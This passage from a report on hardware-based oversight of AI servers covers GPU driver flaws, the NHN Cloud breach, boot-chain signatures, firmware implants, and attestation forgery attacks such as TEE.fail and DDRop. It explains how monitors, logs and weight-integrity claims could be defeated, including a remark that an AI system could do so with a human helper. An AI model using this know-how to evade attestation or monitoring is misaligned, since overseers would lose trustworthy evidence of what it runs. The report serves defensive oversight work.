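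The other 16 flaws were in the vGPU software, which lets virtual machines share a GPU, and they were more severe on average. HardverFokusz.hu's *Kritikus Nvidia-frissítés érkezett régebbi GPU-khoz* (2026) lists one critical flaw, 76 high and 37 medium across the whole bulletin. Subtracting the driver's flaws leaves one critical, 13 high and two medium in the vGPU software. The critical flaw, CVE-2026-47574, scored 9.9 out of 10 on the standard severity scale and affects the Virtual GPU Manager on Linux hosts. GCVE (2025), a public database of flaws, describes an earlier flaw in the same manager that could let a malicious virtual machine overflow a buffer and perhaps run its own code in the manager. The US cybersecurity agency CISA had recorded no exploitation of that earlier flaw.

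A typical high-rated driver flaw requires the attacker to be on the machine already. secualive.jp's *CVE 2026 24190* (2026) describes one from May, with a score of 7.8, in a GPU driver's kernel-mode layer. Without any mistake by another user, someone with an ordinary account could gain improper access to the GPU's resources, and might then run code, raise their privileges or alter data. On a server where an AI company lets agents write and run programs, every agent may have the access such a flaw requires.

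NVIDIA's September bulletin evidently covers newer cards too, although HardverFokusz.hu presents the update as one for three old generations, Maxwell, Pascal and Volta. The fixed versions the site names include 610.88 and 615.71.09, but NVIDIA's 580 series of drivers was the last to support those generations.

TechRadar's *Nvidia tells users to update GPU drivers now or face possible attack* reported that the May update had fixed only 14 flaws, the worst of them rated 8.8. The eightfold rise in four months more likely came from people searching harder than from the driver becoming eight times worse. They may well have used the kind of AI agents that Lebar used to find compiler bugs, though the reports on the bulletin don't identify who found the flaws. Many of the 114 had probably been in the driver for months or years, so a server with every available update in August would still have had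 them.

Installing a new driver means stopping all work on the GPU and replacing the matching firmware and libraries, so operators have a reason to put it off. An overseer can ask which driver version each server runs and when the operator installed it. Asking this takes little effort and is more informative than asking whether the operator "keeps its systems up to date".

### The NHN Cloud breach

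NHN Cloud runs South Korea's National AI Data Center in Gwangju, which opened in October 2023 and handles AI work for about 200 institutions and companies. *NHN클라우드 광주 데이터센터 해킹…“피해 규모 조사 중”* (이, 2026), a report in the Korean newspaper Herald Business, includes part of the company's notice about the breach of the centre.

NHN confirmed that an outsider had gained unauthorised access and installed malware. It put the first attempt at about 5:25 a.m. on 29 November and said the attacker had used a flaw in an NVIDIA GPU driver to get into a container. It also found signs that some customers' virtual servers, running on a compromised hypervisor, had communicated with outside machines. It had not confirmed any leak of personal data. KBY Technologies' *NHN Cloud Nvidia GPU Driver Breach* (2026) dates NHN's confirmation to 5 December and the notice to 6 December, a week after the first attempt.

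NHN had not disclosed the driver version, the flaw, the number of customers affected or the attacker's identity, so outsiders cannot tell whether the flaw was among the 114 in September's bulletin. If it was, NHN had had two months to install the fix, but if NVIDIA didn't yet know about the flaw, prompt updating would not have helped.

NHN also had not explained how the attacker got from the container to the hypervisors. KBY Technologies notes that a flaw in a kernel driver could provide that route, but labels this as its own interpretation. NHN's clean-up suggests another possibility. According to 东方财富网's *英伟达GPU驱动漏洞成突破口 韩国云厂商称数据中心遭网络攻击* (2026), NHN shut down the programming interface of an operations-management tool that the attacker had compromised, and revoked credentials that might have leaked. An attacker who found such credentials could have reached the hypervisors through the management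 tool, without exploiting the driver any further.

Accounts of the damage also differ. According to *Hackers Breach South Korea's National AI Data Center* (Faisal, 2026), NHN said the content of services on the affected virtual servers had been exposed, whereas 东方财富网 describes it as at risk. The second account fits better with the notice as 이 reports it, which mentions communication with outside machines but no confirmed leak.

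None of these accounts mentions a monitor, a log of AI activity or a change to a model's weights. But whoever controls a hypervisor can normally read and change the memory of every virtual machine on it, so none of the three oversight claims could be trusted on a server with a compromised hypervisor without evidence from elsewhere. NHN asked customers to check their firewall and network logs for contact with two addresses. Records from separate network equipment would be useful for this, but a log inside an affected virtual server is much weaker evidence because the attacker could have edited it.

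The breach is not yet evidence on whether drivers with published source are safer. In August, NHN added NVIDIA's B300 GPUs to the site, which work only with the kernel modules whose source NVIDIA publishes. NHN has not disclosed whether the attacker entered through one of those servers, or whether the flaw was in the published part of the driver.

### How a server starts

The server runs a great deal of other code before the driver loads. Server makers try to protect startup with a chain of checks, in which each stage verifies the next before running it.

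The chain begins with a root of trust, a small piece of code or circuitry that the manufacturer fixes in a chip at the factory. Nothing checks this root, and every later check depends on it. A server usually has more than one. The management controller has its own and starts first, because it draws power whenever the server is plugged in. The main processor has another, which it uses when the server is switched on.

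The root of trust holds the maker's public key, or a hash of it, and uses it to check the signature on the first piece of firmware, which is stored in a flash chip on the server board. The maker creates this signature by combining a hash of the firmware with a private key. Anyone with the public key can check the signature, but only someone with the private key can produce it. If the check fails, the machine should stop or load a spare copy of the firmware.

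A well-designed machine also measures each boot stage before running it, by hashing the code and adding the hash to a record that later software can extend but not erase. The signature check can block code from running, but the measurement only records what ran, for later use in an attestation report.

Next, the main processor's firmware sets up the memory and finds the GPUs, network cards and drives. Each device is a small computer with its own firmware, which the main processor usually doesn't check. An H100 GPU checks its own firmware, starting from its Foundation Security Processor, but an old drive or a cheap network card may check very little.

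The firmware then verifies the boot loader, a short program that loads the operating system's kernel, and the kernel can require a signature on every driver. On an NVIDIA server, the GPU also checks NVIDIA's signature on the software for its GPU System Processor, which the driver supplies once the operating system is running.

These checks complicate independent review slightly. Kernel modules compiled from NVIDIA's published source have no signature that the server accepts, so the owner has to sign them with a new key and register it there. The overseer then needs to know who holds the key, because that person can also sign any other driver.

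### What a signature shows

A valid signature shows that someone with the private key approved this exact code. It is good evidence of who made the code and that nobody has altered it since, but it doesn't show what the code does. SolarWinds signed the updates that contained a back door, and NVIDIA's 98 driver flaws were in its official releases.

A signature also does not show that the code is current. An old release with a known flaw still has a valid signature, so an intruder may be able to reinstall it unless the chip records the oldest version it will accept.

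Signature checks also depend on the maker keeping its private key secret. In 2022 the criminal group Lapsus$ stole two code-signing certificates from NVIDIA and published them, and other criminals used them to sign malware. Both certificates had expired, but Windows still accepted drivers signed with them. Two years later the security company Binarly reported that hundreds of computer models relied on a master key that AMI, a large firmware supplier, had intended only for testing. The key's certificate was labelled "DO NOT TRUST", and the private half of the key had leaked onto GitHub.

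Even when the signing key is safe, the code that checks signatures can be wrong. In January 2025, Supermicro, which builds many AI servers, fixed a flaw in how its management controllers validate new firmware. NVIDIA's security researchers had found the flaw. In September, Binarly reported that the fix was incomplete and that it had found a second flaw of the same kind. The controller used a list inside the new firmware file to decide which parts of that file to check, so an altered file could pass with its original signature. One of the flaws also bypassed the controller's hardware root of trust. An attacker first needed administrator access to the controller. Supermicro issued updates and knew of no real attacks.

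A similar error affected AMD's processors at an even lower level. Processors carry out some instructions using microcode, a layer of small internal programs, and AMD distributes signed updates to it. In February 2025, Google's security researchers reported that they could make processors accept microcode that AMD had never signed. AMD's signature check relied on a function that is secure only while its key stays secret, but AMD had copied the key from an example in a public standard and used it in every affected chip. The flaw affected the first four generations of AMD's Zen processors, and AMD later added the fifth to the list.

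To demonstrate the flaw, the researchers changed the instruction that supplies random numbers so that it always returned 4. Encryption relies on those numbers being unpredictable. This was a working example of a danger Ken Thompson described in 1984, when he named microcode as a place to hide a change that no reader of the source could see. The method required full control of the host's operating system, and the altered microcode disappeared when the machine lost power. Getting that control is a serious obstacle for an outside intruder, but a dishonest operator already has it. AMD's protected virtual machines are supposed to be safe from such an operator, and the flaw undermined that protection. AMD fixed it with new microcode and start-up firmware, and there is no public record of anyone using the flaw in an attack.

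### Attacks on management controllers

Attackers have taken over management controllers, which are attractive targets because they can restart a server, view its screen and load a different operating system, all without the operating system detecting it. They have their own processor, memory and often network connection, and security software on the server can't inspect them.

In December 2021 the Iranian security firm Amnpardaz described iLOBleed, an implant it had found in iLO, HPE's management controller, on servers in Iran. The attackers used it to wipe the servers' disks repeatedly. When an administrator tried to update the controller's firmware, the implant blocked the update but displayed the new version number. The login page still had the design of an older version, which was one visible clue. Amnpardaz noted that the servers it examined had no hardware root of trust to check the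 controller's firmware, whereas HPE's next generation did.

AMI's MegaRAC is management software that many server makers build into their products, so one mistake in it can affect machines from several companies. In March 2025 the security firm Eclypsium disclosed a MegaRAC flaw that let an attacker bypass the login and take full control. The flaw received the maximum severity score of 10. The models Eclypsium confirmed as vulnerable included HPE's Cray XD670, an AI server with eight NVIDIA GPUs. AMI had already released a fix, but each server maker had to adapt it and each owner had to install it. In June CISA added the flaw to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit. It was the first management controller flaw on the list. CISA did not disclose who had exploited it or against whom.

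Large AI servers can contain a second controller of this kind. NVIDIA's eight-GPU Hopper board has its own, called the HGX Management Controller. In March 2025, NVIDIA published a high-severity bulletin about two flaws in that board. One flaw let someone with administrator access to the server's ordinary management controller gain the same access to NVIDIA's.

Data centres also run software that manages many servers at once, such as NVIDIA's Infrastructure Controller, which automates the set-up and maintenance of servers that run without a hypervisor. On 22 September 2026 NVIDIA disclosed 14 flaws in it, according to Security NEXT's *「NVIDIA Infrastructure Controller」に複数の脆弱性* (2026). The worst, rated 9.8, was a login credential written into the program, which would be the same in every copy. Another was an important function that required no login. Version 2.0 fixed all 14. The report doesn't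 mention any attacks, but the compromise of NHN's management tool shows that intruders look for software like this.

Attackers have also targeted the main processor's start-up firmware. In 2018 the security company ESET found LoJax, the first implant caught in a real attack on UEFI, the modern form of this firmware. ESET attributed it to Sednit, a group that Western governments link to Russian military intelligence.

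| Finding | Layer | Used in real attacks? | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoJax, 2018 | Start-up firmware | Yes | Rewrite the flash chip or replace the board |
| iLOBleed, 2021 | HPE management controller | Yes | Replace the controller's firmware; later models check it in hardware |
| AMI MegaRAC login flaw, 2025 | Management controllers from several makers | Yes, according to CISA | Update from the server's maker |
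| Supermicro validation flaws, 2025 | Firmware check in management controllers | Demonstrated only | Update |
| AMD microcode flaw, 2025 | Main processor | Demonstrated only | New microcode and start-up firmware |
| NHN Cloud, 2026 | GPU driver | Yes, according to NHN | NHN applied patches but did not name them |

The short list of real attacks probably understates the problem, because few organisations examine their firmware and an implant can falsify what administrators see. The attacks on that list relied on missing checks and weak logins, while researchers devised the more ingenious ways to defeat signature checks.

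### Why reinstalling may not help

Erasing a compromised server's disks and reinstalling the operating system, the usual remedy, does not affect firmware, which is stored in flash chips on the server board and inside individual devices. The firmware runs first at the next start, so an implant in it can infect the new system before any security software loads. LoJax did this on Windows computers and would have survived a disk replacement as well. iLOBleed could wipe a server's disks again after the owner had reinstalled everything.

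Updating the firmware is a better remedy, but the old firmware often carries out the update, so an implant can fake the update, as iLOBleed did. The reliable methods bypass the suspect firmware, for example by rewriting the flash chip from a separate device connected directly to it. This is manageable for one server but very expensive for ten thousand.

Firmware changes can also pass from one customer to the next. In 2019 Eclypsium rented a physical server from IBM's cloud, made a harmless change to its management controller's firmware and returned the server. When it rented the same machine again, the change was still there. IBM responded by rewriting the controllers' firmware before reusing the machines. An evaluator who rents a server to test a model should ask whether the provider rewrites this firmware between customers.

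NIST, the US standards institute, addressed these problems in its *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* of 2018. They apply to the management controller, the GPUs, the network cards and the drives as well as the main start-up firmware, and they have three parts:

- Protection: a device accepts only authenticated updates, and nothing can change its firmware by any other route.
- Detection: the device checks its firmware and critical settings for corruption, using a mechanism that an attacker who has altered the firmware cannot also alter.
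- Recovery: the device can restore a good copy of both from a protected place, even if the working copy is completely corrupt.

A machine counts as resilient if it can protect its firmware, detect damage and recover from it. NIST allows weaker grades for machines that can only protect themselves, or only detect damage and recover. The servers with iLOBleed lacked effective protection and detection, so the attackers could change the firmware and the owners had to spot the change from an outdated login page. The Supermicro machines had protection, but it contained a mistake, which is one reason for NIST to ask for detection and recovery as well.

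The guidelines are voluntary and were written to keep a machine working as its maker intended. They don't help against a subverted supplier, because the good copy the machine restores would contain the same hidden change. A restored copy may also be old and have known flaws, so the operator has to update it before putting the machine back to work.

### How much open firmware covers

Three open projects would let outsiders read more of this code. OpenBMC is a Linux-based system for management controllers. The Linux Foundation has hosted it since 2018, with support from Google, IBM, Intel, Meta and Microsoft. OpenTitan, which Google launched with the British non-profit lowRISC in 2019, is an open design for a separate root-of-trust chip. Caliptra, from AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, is a root of trust that chip designers build into a larger chip, such as a processor or an accelerator. It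 gives the chip an identity, checks the first firmware to load and records that firmware's hash.

Among open projects, OpenBMC has made the most progress in AI servers. NVIDIA bases the management firmware of its GB200 systems on it, and several large cloud companies run their own versions. These versions differ, and manufacturers add private code, so a review of the public project covers only part of what a particular server runs. Open code can also contain serious flaws. OpenBMC 2.9 had one that let an attacker bypass the login and take full control, much like the one in AMI's closed product. With OpenBMC, though, an overseer or other outsider can examine the flaw and the fix, and can build the corrected version. They can install it only if the server accepts their signature, and many servers accept only the manufacturer's.

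OpenTitan chips went into production in 2025 and were used early on in Chromebook laptops, but they are still rare in AI servers. Caliptra's first complete design came out in 2024, two years after the H100, so the many H100s in service don't contain it. Caliptra can reach data centres only as new generations of chips replace old ones, and a buyer has to ask whether each model includes it.

| Start-up stage | Open option | What remains closed on a typical NVIDIA server |
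|---|---|---|
| Root of trust on the server board | OpenTitan | Usually the whole chip |
| Root of trust inside a processor or GPU | Caliptra | All of it on the H100 |
| Management controller | OpenBMC | The maker's additions and the controller's chip |
| Main start-up firmware | Partial open versions | Usually most of it |
| GPU firmware | None | All of it |
| Operating system and kernel driver | Linux and NVIDIA's published modules | The user-space half of the driver |

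OpenTitan and Caliptra make the mechanism that checks firmware public, so outsiders can look for mistakes like AMD's, but the firmware it approves can stay secret. A future GPU with Caliptra inside could load the same closed NVIDIA firmware as today. An auditor could confirm how the GPU checked that firmware, but would still need NVIDIA's cooperation to learn what the firmware does.

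## What hardware attestation proves about a machine

An overseer who cannot read a GPU's firmware can still get evidence of which firmware the GPU loaded. That evidence is an attestation report, which the GPU signs with a key unique to that chip. Apple, Google and Meta use similar reports to support their privacy promises for some AI services. The reports are meant to be impossible to forge, but since 2025 several research teams have forged the main processor's half of the evidence, one of them with a device that cost $159 to build.

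### From a key in the chip to a signed report

Gu and colleagues traced the whole attestation procedure on an H100. The procedure relies on certificates, which are signed statements that a public key belongs to a particular device or organisation.

1. During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a secret device key into the chip. Nobody can change this key, and only a security processor inside the GPU can use it. NVIDIA issues a certificate for the matching public key.
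2. When the GPU starts, it combines a secret in the chip with measurements of its firmware to produce a separate attestation key. Different firmware would produce a different key. The device key signs a certificate for the attestation key.
3. A program called the verifier collects five certificates, two from the GPU and three from NVIDIA's driver, which together link the attestation key to NVIDIA's root certificate. A compromised driver could supply a false root, so the verifier substitutes its own copy. It also asks an NVIDIA server whether any of the certificates has been revoked.
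4. The verifier requests the report, which the GPU signs with the attestation key. Besides the 64 hashes, the report contains the version numbers of the driver and the GPU's start-up firmware.
5. The verifier downloads NVIDIA's reference values for those versions, checks NVIDIA's signature on them and compares them with the hashes in the report. A single mismatch means failure.
6. If everything matches, the user can mark the GPU as ready for work.

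The GPU and the driver also need shared keys to encrypt the data that passes between them. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) states that the GPU releases these keys only after the attestation evidence passes. In Gu and colleagues' reconstruction of the H100, the two sides agree on a master secret earlier, while the GPU is starting up. In both accounts, the user's data should stay off the GPU until the checks have passed.

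Another kind of key release is more useful for oversight. A model's owner can encrypt the weights and keep the decryption key on a remote server, which sends the key only to machines whose attestation reports match an approved list. If every entry on that list includes a particular monitor, nobody can use that copy of the weights without the monitor. This restrains an AI company only if someone else controls the key server and the company has no unencrypted copy of the weights.

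### Where the main processor comes in

NVIDIA's protected mode needs a confidential virtual machine, which the server's main processor isolates from the rest of the server. Intel's technology for this is TDX, and AMD's is SEV-SNP. Both are trusted execution environments, parts of a processor designed to keep data and code safe from the machine's operator. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with a key that the hypervisor never receives, and it can sign its own attestation report.

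An overseer needs the processor's report at least as much as the GPU's. The GPU hashes its own firmware but reports only a version number for the driver, and it doesn't measure the serving software, the monitor or the log. Those programs run inside the virtual machine. The processor's report includes a launch measurement, which is a hash of what the virtual machine contained when it started.

The weights are usually loaded later, from a separate file. The evidence covers them only if measured software hashes the file and adds the result to a report. *PAL\*M* (2026), a proposal for attesting to properties of large generative models, uses TDX and the H100 together. It allows for an attacker who controls the host, but it assumes that TDX works as Intel describes and that the H100's hardware is trustworthy. Even a correct hash describes the weights only when they are loaded, and bits in GPU memory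 can flip afterwards.

The verifier that Gu and colleagues describe also runs inside the virtual machine, so someone outside the building learns about the GPU through that virtual machine and has to establish that the virtual machine is genuine before believing its reports. If the processor's report is forged, the program that sent it could also pass along a genuine GPU report from a different computer.

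### What a matching hash supports

If both reports pass every check, the overseer may want to make three claims about the GPU, but the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

| Statement | Evidence in the GPU's report | What could still make it false |
|---|---|---|
| This is a genuine NVIDIA chip | Certificates that lead back to the key in the chip | A stolen key, or a false certificate from NVIDIA |
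| It loaded this exact firmware | Signed hashes | A flaw in the code that takes the measurements |
| This firmware does only what it should | None | A mistake or a hidden function in NVIDIA's code |

Hashes work just as well for closed code as for open code, so secrecy doesn't weaken the first two statements. For the third, the overseer has to rely on NVIDIA's engineers and build system, because firmware with a hidden function would also match NVIDIA's list.

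Attestation also fails to detect accidental flaws in genuine firmware. In 2026 Intel disclosed an authentication flaw in the TDX module, the firmware that manages confidential virtual machines on its processors, that could give a privileged attacker access to protected data. Intel rated its severity 7.0 out of 10, a score lowered partly by the complexity of the attack. Until it was updated, an affected machine could correctly report that it was running genuine Intel firmware. Attestation becomes more useful once a flaw is public, because the overseer can then refuse any machine that reports the old version.

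Intel gives more reason to trust its TDX module than NVIDIA does to trust its GPU firmware. Intel publishes the module's source code, and *Safeguarding Foundational Technologies* (Valamehr, 2026) describes joint security work on TDX with Google. Google is a large cloud company with its own reasons to find flaws early, so its work is stronger evidence than a second review by Intel would be. No comparable outside review of NVIDIA's GPU firmware appears to be public.

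### What outsiders could establish about the H100

Gu and colleagues' analysis, first released in 2025, is the closest thing to such a review. Some of its findings were reassuring. Only 1,042 of the control-register fields the team tried to read, or 0.02%, still returned values, and the driver sent its commands to the GPU in encrypted form.

They also found gaps in what that encryption covered. The data that tracks the next item to read or write in the command queue was unencrypted and could be changed. A hostile host could see when commands passed and might be able to repeat, reorder or drop some of them. The driver signs its orders to the GPU to erase freed memory, but the signal that the GPU has finished was unprotected. A false signal could cause the driver to treat old data as erased when it was still there. The researchers reported all of this to NVIDIA.

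How serious these gaps are depends on code the team couldn't read. The GPU's firmware may reject a command that arrives out of order, in which case the exposed bookkeeping leaks some information but does little other harm. The team could identify what an attacker might try but often couldn't tell whether the GPU would stop it.

The limits were greatest for ordinary CUDA work, which includes copying the weights and GPU programs to the GPU. The researchers could offer only a "reasoned speculation" about how NVIDIA must protect this data. Their reasoning is plausible, because unencrypted transfers would defeat the purpose of the protected mode, but it is still an inference about the path that the weight-integrity claim depends on most.

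### TEE.fail

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a small security company disclosed an attack on the processor's half of the evidence. They placed a device between a server's processor and its DDR5 memory, the current standard for servers, and observed the encrypted traffic (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026, *TEE.fail*). Their equipment used second-hand parts and cost less than $1,000, whereas earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000.

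On an Intel machine that had every update and a fully trusted status, the team obtained a key that vouches for attestation reports. The key let them sign a report describing any software they liked, on any processor, with no protection in place. On AMD's latest server processors, they took secret signing keys from a program inside a confidential virtual machine, despite a feature AMD had added to stop earlier attacks of this kind.

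Researchers ran unprotected AI workloads that passed NVIDIA's attestation, without having to break the GPU. They combined a forged Intel report with a genuine report from a GPU in another computer. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys* quotes their explanation that the confidential virtual machine is the "trust anchor" for NVIDIA's system.

Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and the Xeon 6 as affected, and repeats that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. AMD took the same position and, according to The Hacker News (2025), planned no fix. The Hacker News also reported no sign that anyone had used the method in a real attack.

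Intel's position is reasonable for a hospital that rents servers from a large cloud company, because the hospital mainly fears intruders and dishonest administrators, and the cloud company guards its buildings. But Chuang and colleagues point out that many people use these environments so that they don't have to trust the operator. An overseer checking on an AI company has the same reason to use them.

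Of the four parties who might defeat oversight, TEE.fail is most useful to a dishonest operator, who owns the server and can open it at any time. An outside intruder rarely has physical access, an AI system would need a person to carry out the attack, and a subverted supplier has easier methods. A stolen key also works away from the machine it came from, so an inspector who examined every server running the model might find nothing attached to any of them.

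The problem cannot be fixed on existing processors. Intel told the researchers that a microcode update cannot change how its processors encrypt memory. An earlier Intel design for personal computers had stronger encryption but covered only 512 megabytes of memory. The server version covers up to a terabyte, and Intel gave up some of the protection to reach that size.

Some users now accept reports only from particular processors that they know are in secure buildings. Intel and Flashbots, a company that works on the Ethereum blockchain, have each proposed ways to prove cryptographically that a machine is in an identified provider's data centre. This helps a customer who trusts the provider but worries about impostors. An overseer who suspects the provider would instead need tamper-evident seals, cameras or a building that somebody else guards.

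### Newer attacks in 2026

The Intel forgery in TEE.fail undermines the claim that the report came from a genuine, protected processor. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) attacks the measurement instead. Its $159 device drops some of the processor's writes to memory, so the processor continues with old data. On Intel TDX, the researchers started a virtual machine with software they chose and replaced its launch measurement with that of a trusted one. The processor then signed a report that was authentic except that it described the wrong software.

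DDRop is also easier to hide than earlier devices. It runs at the memory's full speed, while earlier DDR5 devices slowed the memory down, and someone can install it in minutes during a single visit. In TDX's default mode, the team could also switch another customer's virtual machine into a debugging state and read its memory without changing the machine's attestation status. Intel's stronger memory-integrity mode blocks this attack but not the forged measurement.

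An attacker may not need to touch the server. The subheading of Goodin's (2025) article on TEE.fail, *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, contrasted cheap physical attacks with a hostile operating system, which trusted execution environments could supposedly withstand. *Mior* (2026), however, describes a software-only attack on AMD's SEV-SNP, in which a malicious hypervisor can read and change a confidential virtual machine's memory or forge a valid attestation report. Outside intruders are therefore a concern again, since the attacker at NHN Cloud apparently reached hypervisors. GPUs that depend on an affected AMD virtual machine inherit the weakness.

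| Attack | What the attacker needs | Protected data exposed | Attestation forged |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEE.fail, 2025 | Physical access | Intel and AMD | Intel, and NVIDIA's through it |
| DDRop, 2026 | One short visit and control of the host | Intel | Intel |
| Mior, 2026 | Control of the hypervisor | AMD | AMD |
| SKYFALL, 2026 | Privileged software on the host | AMD | None reported |
| TDXRay, 2026 | Control of the host | Intel, by inference | None reported |

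The last two threaten secrecy more than oversight. *SKYFALL* recovers data from AMD's confidential virtual machines and obtains decrypted copies of AMD's microcode updates, which outsiders normally cannot read. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) says that Mior and Skyfall both expose data, but only Mior also alters memory and forges reports. TDXRay infers secrets from how a program uses memory. Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) says that software inside the virtual machine can prevent this by following Intel's guidance.

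No change to server processors has yet ruled out attacks through physical access. *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* (Amir, November 2026) reported that AMD was building protection into the back of its silicon. The chips in that report are FPGAs, which are reconfigurable, and not the processors that host confidential virtual machines. Protecting the back of a processor would probably not stop an attack that uses a device between the processor and its memory.

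### Hopper and Blackwell

NVIDIA introduced its protected mode with the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and extended it in Blackwell. The largest change affects models that need several GPUs.

| | Hopper | Blackwell |
|---|---|---|
| Data between the virtual machine and GPU | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| Data in GPU memory | Behind a firewall, not encrypted | Behind a firewall, not encrypted |
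| Links between GPUs | Kept private by giving one customer the whole group | Encrypted |
| GPUs per customer in an eight-GPU server | One or all eight | One, two, four or eight |
| Loss of speed when serving language models | 4–8% (H100) | 1–3% tuned, 30–40% untuned (B200); 1–28% (B300) |
| Loss of speed in training | No figure in these studies | 10–13% (B200) |

Sources disagree about whether data in GPU memory is encrypted. Asad and Grunseid say it is, but Gu and colleagues and *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) describe a firewall that blocks access to unencrypted data. Yin and Wang's measurements are also consistent with a firewall, because calculations that stayed on a B300 ran at 99.8% of their normal speed.

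Blackwell's more flexible sharing adds a gap in the evidence. On a B300 server, software on the host connects the GPUs and sets the routes data takes between them. Yin and Wang found that a customer can check that the connections are working, but cannot confirm which version of the software is running or what routes it has set. The host's operator, whom the protected mode is supposed to exclude, still controls this software.

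Protection adds time mainly because data and commands must cross between the virtual machine and the GPU in encrypted form. Asad and Grunseid found that sending one GPU program took 15.7 microseconds with protection and 3.45 without it. In a test that sent about 181 programs for each token, protection made each step 2.41 times as long. When they recorded the whole step in advance and sent it as one unit, the ratio fell to 1.04.

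This explains the wide range of figures for Blackwell. Yin and Wang measured a loss of 1.1% on a lightly loaded B300, but 27.6% on a busy one running a model that needed many small transfers. In another of their tests, changing one setting recovered 57% of the loss. In *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) found losses of 4–8% on the H100, which shrank as the workload grew. Faster GPUs don't help, because they speed up the calculations but not the crossings. Yin and Wang work at Phala Network, and Asad and Grunseid at Confidential.ai. Both companies have an interest in showing that protection causes little loss, though both teams also published their worst results. The B300 figures come from single runs.

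An operator can therefore use the protected mode for most serving, if its engineers adjust the software. However, Asad and Grunseid report that NVIDIA's profiler cannot trace GPU programs in this mode, because the traces might leak protected data. The traces could otherwise have given an overseer a record of what the GPU ran, separate from the serving software's log.

### AI services that publish their software

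Attestation is more informative when outsiders can examine the software behind the hashes. Apple designed Private Cloud Compute, announced in 2024, around this idea. The service uses servers with Apple's own chips to handle AI requests too large for an iPhone. Apple puts the hash of every production release in an append-only public record, and the phone sends its data only to a server whose attestation matches an entry there.

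Apple promised to publish each release within 90 days so that researchers could inspect the software identified by the hash. For the first time for any Apple product, the releases included unencrypted start-up code and the firmware of the Secure Enclave, Apple's security processor. Most of the released software was machine code, with source for only some components. In October 2024 Apple also provided tools for running the software on a Mac with demonstration models, and offered up to $1 million for the most serious flaws. Researchers can examine the program that handles requests, but these tools don't let them test the production weights.

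Google announced a similar service, Private AI Compute, which runs on TPUs and AMD processors, in November 2025. The security firm NCC Group reviewed it that year and found a timing weakness that could reveal who had sent a request under certain conditions. The firm also found three flaws in the attestation software that could have interrupted the service or allowed attacks on its protocol. Google rated the timing weakness as low risk and said it was working on fixes. NCC Group concluded that Google had strongly limited the exposure of user data unless Google as a whole decided to expose it. That exception matters to an overseer, whose main concern is a company that acts deliberately.

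Meta's Private Processing, which summarises WhatsApp messages among other tasks, uses AMD's confidential virtual machines and NVIDIA GPUs. Trail of Bits examined it before launch and found flaws that could have broken its privacy guarantees. In one, the virtual machine loaded some settings after the measurement, so changing them would not have altered the hash. In another, the software accepted the firmware version a server reported without checking it against AMD's certificate. Meta fixed these problems. Neither flaw involved a broken chip, and the attestation report would still have looked correct.

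The SC Media article *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden into the protocol that combines attestation with an encrypted connection. The researchers found that a client could verify a legitimate server while its data went to a compromised one. They tested seven ways of tying the attestation report to the connection, and none prevented this. The weakness affected Meta's service and Contrast, a product from the German company Edgeless Systems.

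| Service | Who makes the chips | What outsiders can check | What stays closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple Private Cloud Compute | Apple | Public hashes, software releases and some source | Most source code and the chip design |
| Google Private AI Compute | Google and AMD | NCC Group's findings | TPU firmware and chip design |
| Meta Private Processing | AMD and NVIDIA | Public hashes and Trail of Bits' findings | NVIDIA's GPU firmware and the chip designs |

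Apple is the most open about its software, but it also makes the chips and issues their certificates. An outside observer monitors how Apple certifies each server, which reduces the need to trust Apple but doesn't remove it. Meta operates its servers but other companies make the chips, so faking a report would require a broken chip, a stolen key or a supplier's help. The best arrangement for oversight would combine Apple's publication of its software with Meta's separation of operator and chip maker. It would still include closed GPU firmware if the GPUs came from NVIDIA.

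## Checking a model's outputs by re-running them on a separate machine

Attestation depends on a report from the machine being checked, and researchers have forged such reports. Re-execution avoids relying on such a report by repeating some of the work on a separate machine. The operator runs the model on its usual large, mostly closed system and logs requests and replies. A checker re-runs a random sample of the logged requests on the separate machine and compares the results with the logged replies. If they match, the checker has good evidence that the large system ran the right weights correctly, without anyone having to read its drivers, firmware or compilers. The comparison works much like diverse double-compiling, except that two untampered machines often produce slightly different results because they round differently.

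### How a seed makes a reply repeatable

Language models normally choose their tokens partly at random, so two honest runs of one request can give different replies. But the random numbers come from a formula that starts with a number called the seed, and anyone who knows the seed can reproduce them all. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, use this to check replies from vLLM, a widely used program for serving models. It picks each token in four steps:

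1. The model gives every possible next token a score.
2. The seed produces one random number for each of those tokens.
3. The program multiplies the random numbers by the temperature, a setting that controls how varied the text is, and adds them to the scores.
4. The token with the highest total comes next.

Suppose the model scores "agreement" at 2.0 and "contract" at 1.6, the random numbers are 0.3 and 0.9, and the temperature is 1. The totals are 2.3 and 2.5, so the program writes "contract". With the same seed, it will write "contract" again.

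The checker feeds the request and the logged reply through the model together. A single pass gives the scores at every position, each based on the logged text before it. The checker then adds the random numbers to the scores and works out which token should have been chosen at each position. It doesn't generate the reply again, because one different token would change everything after it. Checking this way is also typically three to five times faster than generating the text, because the accelerator can process all the positions at once.

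### Telling rounding from cheating

In the example, "contract" scored 0.2 higher than "agreement", and a rounding difference of a thousandth could not change that order. If the gap had been 0.0001, an honest checker might have got "agreement". Karvonen and colleagues therefore measure how far each logged token's score falls below that of the checker's top choice. The gap is zero for a matching token and would be 0.2 for a logged "agreement". They average these gaps over many tokens and compare the average with results from machines they know to be honest.

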